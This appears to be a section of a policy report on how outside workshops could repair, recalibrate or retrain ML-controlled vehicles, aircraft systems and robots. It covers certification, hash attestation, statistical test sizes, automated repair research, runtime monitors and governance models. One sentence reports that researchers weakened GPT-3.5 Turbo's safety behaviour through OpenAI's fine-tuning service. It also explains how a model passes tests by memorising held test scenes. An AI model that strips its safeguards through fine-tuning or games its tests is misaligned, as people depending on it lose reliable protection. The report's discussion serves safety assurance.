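The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a different kind of evidence. In its 2024 guidance paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and test the finished model again on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply these general rules to particular areas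 of aviation.

The 2024 paper covers only models whose parameters stay fixed after approval, not models that keep learning in flight. According to the paper, companies should also choose which data to record in service so that they can keep assessing safety. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap similarly separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in use.

If the regulator approves a fixed model, retraining it changes an approved design. A repair station could reload the approved file after replacing a computer, but it could not sign for a model it had retrained. An outside developer could in principle seek a supplemental type certificate. The US company Avidyne and the Swiss start-up Daedalean sought one for PilotEye, a system that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images. PilotEye is an added system with its own cameras, so its developers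 did not need another manufacturer's weights or training data. A company that wanted to retrain an existing model would need both, and maintenance instructions would not normally include them.

### What other sectors could copy

Limiting each workshop to the work it can show it is equipped to do would suit cars, medical devices and robots. For example, a garage could qualify to calibrate the cameras of three car brands without qualifying to work on the braking software. Having a named person sign for each job would also help investigators, who currently struggle to find out who last calibrated a crashed car. The US rule on maintenance instructions would be a good model for other sectors if lawmakers closed its gap for components and let workshops enforce it.

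Aviation's paperwork would be harder to copy. Overhauling an airliner's engine can cost millions of dollars, so a few hours of inspection and record-keeping hardly affect the price. Two extra hours at a typical US garage rate of $140 an hour would add $280 to a windscreen replacement that might otherwise cost $250. US airlines also fly fewer than 10,000 aircraft, while Americans own more than 280 million road vehicles. A car regulator could not inspect garages as closely as the FAA is supposed to inspect repair stations, so it would have to rely heavily on automatic records and spot checks.

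Airlines are expert customers that employ engineers, audit their contractors and remain legally responsible for the condition of their aircraft. An airline exposed the AOG fraud. Hospitals with their own technicians can play much of this role, and so can large warehouses that use robots. Most drivers cannot judge a calibration report, and the owner of a home robot would have even less information. For these customers, an insurer or inspector would have to do the checking that an airline does for itself.

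Aviation also depends on specifications precise enough to test. US rules allow an ordinary altimeter an error of 20 feet at sea level and 180 feet at 30,000 feet, so any competent workshop can tell whether it passes. Manufacturers could publish equally clear tolerances for a car's camera or a robot's force sensor, but not for everything a pedestrian detector should recognise. A careful technician's signature on a retrained detector would therefore give much less assurance than the same technician's signature on an altimeter.

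Supplemental type certificates are a better precedent for retraining because they require evidence about the changed design before anyone installs it. The FDA already does something similar when it clears a medical device that an outsider has altered, but UN Regulation 156 gives an independent workshop no such way to get a change to a car's braking model approved. Approval would cost too much for a garage that wanted to retrain one customer's car. A specialist firm could spread the cost over thousands of cars of the same model, just as Garmin can sell one approved autopilot design to many Cessna owners.

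## Checking a device after outside work

A signature on a retrained model gives little assurance unless the signer can show that their checks would have caught a dangerous change. Some of these checks are quick enough for any garage to run, but others take thousands of test cases and make sense only for a firm that supplies many devices. The first step is to confirm which model the car is running, because test results for one model don't show whether another is safe.

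### Which software is in the device

Suppose a firm has retrained a braking model so that it no longer brakes for shadows, and a workshop has loaded it into a customer's car. The workshop first records the versions of the firmware, the model and the threshold file. Someone can edit a file without changing its version number, so the workshop also compares each file's hash (the fingerprint used in code signing) with the hash of the file that passed the tests.

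A tampered device could still report the hash of a file it isn't running. Remote attestation makes this much harder. As the device starts, a security chip records the hash of each piece of software that loads. An inspector then sends a random number, and the chip signs the recorded hashes and that number with a key that stays inside the chip. Because the number is new each time, the device cannot replay an old answer.

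A hash can be correct even if the camera points the wrong way, so the record should also list the sensors' part numbers, the stored calibration values, the date and who did the work.

Attestation can also tie a model to its test results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a developer loads an encrypted model, and an auditor loads encrypted tests, into a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the score. Neither side sees the other's files. After a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

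The prototype tested a small language model on ordinary processors, at 21.7 times the cost of running it on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to cut the extra cost to about five times, which would be affordable for a single test of a model that thousands of cars share. But everyone must trust the company that made the secure hardware, and a flaw in that hardware could expose both the model and the tests. The signed score may also be poor, because attestation would certify whatever result the test produced. In one of the prototype's tests, the model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases.

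### How many tests are enough

Once the repairer knows which model is in the car, regression tests can show whether it does what the old one did. Chen and Das recommend assessing a repaired model against the checklist that revealed the fault. For the braking model, the firm would run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and examine every scene that only the new version gets wrong.

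Testers also need to know how often the device might fail in scenes that nobody has recorded. If it fails with probability p each time it meets a certain hazard, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, the device would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial, so about 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

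Insisting on a perfect record also rejects many good devices. A tester can allow a failure or two in exchange for more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing for a device that really fails once in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The tester must choose the number of trials in advance. Otherwise a firm could keep adding trials after each failure until a lucky run lowered the failure rate.

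The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand video frames of the same pedestrian amount to little more than one trial, and 3,000 daylight scenes give no assurance about performance at night. If a regulator wanted the same assurance for each of ten combinations of light, weather and type of road user, the firm would need 30,000 scenes. Even then, a robot that hands over 1,000 parcels a day could meet the standard and still fail almost daily.

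*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated car that did nothing unsafe in 1,000 runs. Formal verification, a mathematical analysis that covers every state the car could reach, still found a possible violation after three time steps. This could be a rare failure that the runs had missed, or a false alarm caused by the analysis's cautious approximations. The runs could not show which, because their results were compatible with a failure rate of up to three in 1,000.

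### Who should hold the tests

A repairer who has the test scenes can train the model on them. The model may then pass by memorising the answers, and the 3/n rule does not apply because the trials no longer represent new situations.

Even if the scenes are secret, a firm that can try as often as it likes may eventually pass by chance. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a firm submits 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Whoever holds the tests should therefore limit the number of attempts or draw new scenes for each one.

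The manufacturer usually has the best tests, but it may also compete with the repairer and profit when the repairer's model fails. A repairer who tests its own work has an incentive to pass it. An independent laboratory or regulator would be a better choice to hold the tests. It could publish some scenes for practice, keep others sealed, and add new ones after accidents. With a protocol like that of Schnabl and colleagues, the manufacturer could contribute scenes without revealing them to a competitor. An independent party would still have to inspect the sealed tests, since a manufacturer could include scenes that even its own model would fail.

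### Automated repair of models

Researchers have built programs that find unsafe behaviour in a controller and retrain the controller automatically. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simulated run that breaks a safety rule, such as a car following the one ahead too closely. A search program looks for a small correction to the controller's commands, such as braking earlier, that would have kept the run safe. The corrected run then becomes training data.

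The researchers retrained six small controllers in three ways, which differed in how the program chose among possible corrections. They then tested each controller on 1,000 new runs.

| Controller | Safe runs before repair | Best repair | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 76.0% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 72.3% |
| Engine fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 99.6% | 83.7% |
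| Engine fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 98.1% | 97.8% |

The best repair for each controller made it safer, but six of the 18 repairs made a controller less safe. The method of choosing corrections that worked best for the second cruise controller cut the first one's share of safe runs to 76.0%. A repairer therefore could not have assumed that a method that worked on one controller would work on another. Even the best result, 99.6%, left four unsafe runs in 1,000.

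Later methods try to protect what already works. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from every room except the kitchen. Ordinary retraining might fix the kitchen route but break the one from the living room. The paper's repair program divides the starting positions into regions and uses formal verification to find those where the controller already succeeds. It then searches for a repair by randomly changing the controller's parameters, with a barrier in the search to protect those regions. In simulation, the regions that had passed verification still passed after the repair. The program repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for a toy car that has to climb a hill.

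Kresse and colleagues repair a controller without retraining it. Their program divides the possible states into small cells and changes the controller's action only in cells that could lead to danger, so behaviour elsewhere stays the same. For the simulated car that had passed 1,000 runs, it changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. In a separate cruise-control test, it repaired all five controllers. The method needs a special type of controller and a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves. So far it handles only systems described by a few numbers, such as distance and relative speed, and it cannot yet certify a model that interprets camera images.

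For robots that do use cameras, the results are more modest. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left a vision-language-action model unchanged and added a small network, with 0.52% as many parameters, to correct the model's actions when it seems about to fail. Average success on three real tasks (ordering blocks, stacking bowls and folding a dishcloth) rose from 41.1% to 57.8%. A cruder approach, fine-tuning the model on whole runs labelled as successes or failures, lowered success in simulation from 49.5% to 40.75%. These figures measure only whether the robot finished its task, and the HazardArena experiments showed that a more competent robot can also be more dangerous.

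*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) warns that subtle changes to a neural network's weights can significantly alter its performance. According to *VLA-Forget* (2026), a repair that removes the visual trigger for an unwanted action may leave the tendency to perform it in another part of the robot's model. A regulator therefore shouldn't waive tests just because a repairer changed only a few parameters.

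### Monitors that limit a model's actions

An independent monitor can stop some dangerous actions that the tests missed. A simple example is Openpilot's separate processor, which blocks commands when the driver brakes. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a safety controller predicts whether the learned controller is heading for an unsafe state and takes over if so. Frequent switching between the two can worsen the device's performance, so the researchers used data from the safety controller to retrain the learned one until it needed fewer interventions.

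Other monitors correct an action instead of taking over. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict whether a robot arm's next action would lead it to break a rule. If the network predicts a violation, the program adjusts the action before the arm moves. The program needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so an outsider could use it without the controller's weights. It added about 1.3 milliseconds per step on average, which is fast enough for real-time use.

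The monitor helped most where the original controller was weakest. Success at inserting a peg into a hole rose from 82% to 86% with one controller and from 92% to 98% with another. One set of results shows success at balancing a ball falling from 100% to 93%, but the paper also reports 100% for what appears to be the same test, so the lower figure may be an error. The rules mostly defined success at the task, such as keeping the ball near the middle of a tray, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventing injuries.

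A learned monitor also needs checking. In tests, the networks Wang and colleagues trained classified 83% to 94% of cases correctly. Each network learned from runs of one controller, so retraining that controller could make the network's predictions less reliable. Choosing the right response is also difficult. *ForkCast* (2026) points out that a robot may need a new camera view if something hides the object, but a different arm movement if the object has moved.

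A fixed limit on speed or force is less flexible, but it keeps working no matter who retrains the model. A car can brake for a pedestrian its model has missed only if a second system detects people independently, such as a radar that can apply the brakes.

### Updating the safety case

The results of these checks belong in the device's safety case. Under UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, the developer must have a safety case and should keep it up to date as the product changes.

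Suppose a driverless car's safety case includes the claim that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The evidence includes measurements of the camera's noise in the dark, tests of the model on night scenes, and the car's stopping distance. Fitting a different camera undermines the noise measurements, and also the model tests because the model will receive different pictures. Retraining the model undermines only the model tests. New brake pads affect the stopping distance. The repairer can repeat the affected tests and keep the other results, but only if the safety case records which evidence depends on which part.

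*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with mathematical proofs. Each proof uses a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, positive for dangerous states and zero or below for starting states. The system stays safe if the controller can never move it from a state at or below zero to a positive one. When a new obstacle appears, the method revises the proof only in a box around the obstacle, changing the controller there if necessary, and then checks that the system can safely enter and leave the box.

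This repair worked for all five obstacles added to each of four simple simulated systems. It was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining from scratch when retraining succeeded, but performance fell by 16.2%. In one comparison over 200 runs with three obstacles, the repaired system always succeeded, while a runtime monitor succeeded 97% of the time and took about six times as much computing time. The obstacles in that comparison stayed in place, and a monitor is better suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

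The safety case also needs updating when someone discovers a security flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where experts warned that fixing a flaw in a model may require retraining and may lower its ordinary performance. A fix may also not carry over to versions that users have fine-tuned locally, so a hospital that retrains its own copy would have to test each of the manufacturer's later fixes on that copy.

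### Staged release and incident reports

A firm that supplies many devices can release a new model gradually. It may first run the new model in the background, where the model receives real sensor data but controls nothing, and examine the cases where the old and new models' outputs differ. The firm then lets the new model control a small group of devices and keeps the old version ready to reinstall.

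If 100 robots each make 100 handovers a day, they complete 300,000 in 30 days. If none fails, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below one in 100,000, provided that the handovers are varied enough to count as independent. A laboratory could hardly test that many handovers. However, the people receiving the parcels bear the risk, so a staged release should follow the other checks, not replace them. A garage that retrains a model for one customer's car has no fleet for a staged release.

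After release, incident reports should include the software hashes, the latest calibration values, and the last party to change the device, with the date and type of work. The last party to change the device is not necessarily responsible for the incident. If one company retrained the model in March and another replaced the windscreen in May, a report naming only the windscreen fitter could mislead. The device should keep a full history of changes, and the report should make it available to investigators.

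### Three ways to organise outside work

An institution must enforce these checks. A government could open devices to everyone and rely on liability, license repairers to work from approved data, or require manufacturers to let outsiders retrain models through a manufacturer-controlled interface.

| Level of intervention | Open access with liability | Licensed repairers with approved data | Manufacturer's interface |
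|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a part | Anyone may fit it and answers for careless work | A licensed workshop follows the manual and signs | Can register the part but not inspect the fitting |
| Calibrating a sensor | Anyone with the procedure and tools | A workshop qualified for that device records the result | Can check the readings but not the position of the target |
| Installing an update | Anyone may install it or return to an older version | The workshop installs an approved version and checks its hash | The manufacturer sends it directly |
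| Changing settings or writing a patch | Anyone may do it and must defend the tests in court | Settings within approved ranges; a patch needs separate approval | Settings within the manufacturer's limits; patches only if it accepts them |
| Retraining the model | Anyone who can obtain the weights and load a new model | A specialist wins approval for a finished model, which workshops install | The outsider supplies data; the manufacturer trains, tests and signs |
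| Main failure | It acts after the injury, and the firm may be unable to pay | It stops where the approved data stop | The manufacturer can refuse, overcharge or shut down |

Open access suits work that another workshop can inspect, such as fitting a camera. It suits retraining much less well, because an injured person must show that the new parameters caused the failure. The firm that retrained the model may also be too small to pay compensation. If it sold a retrained braking model for 2,000 cars at €200 each, it would take in €400,000, and compensation for one lifelong injury could exceed that. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers could demand test results before the sale.

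Licensing repair workshops, as aviation does, adds checks before anyone is hurt. But a licence is of little use without instructions and tolerances. If the manufacturer withholds them or goes bankrupt, a licensed workshop may be as unable to do the repair as an unlicensed one. Hardly any approved instructions and tolerances exist yet for retraining, so regulators would first have to decide what evidence to accept.

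The idea of retraining through an interface comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed that developers keep AI models on their own servers, let users modify them remotely, and vet each change for safety. Shevlane notes that vehicles cannot always rely on an internet connection, so their models have to run on board. A manufacturer could still retrain a car's model on its servers and send back a signed file. An outside repairer would never need the weights, and the manufacturer could run its full set of tests.

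Retraining a model through the manufacturer's own interface can still make it less safe. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the manufacturer has to test the retrained model as well as screen the training data.

The interface also gives the manufacturer control over its competitors' work. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that such access centralises power, and replies that governments could set the rules or an independent body could host models from many developers. That body could also keep retraining a model after its manufacturer closed, if it held the deposited weights and tests, and a signing key.
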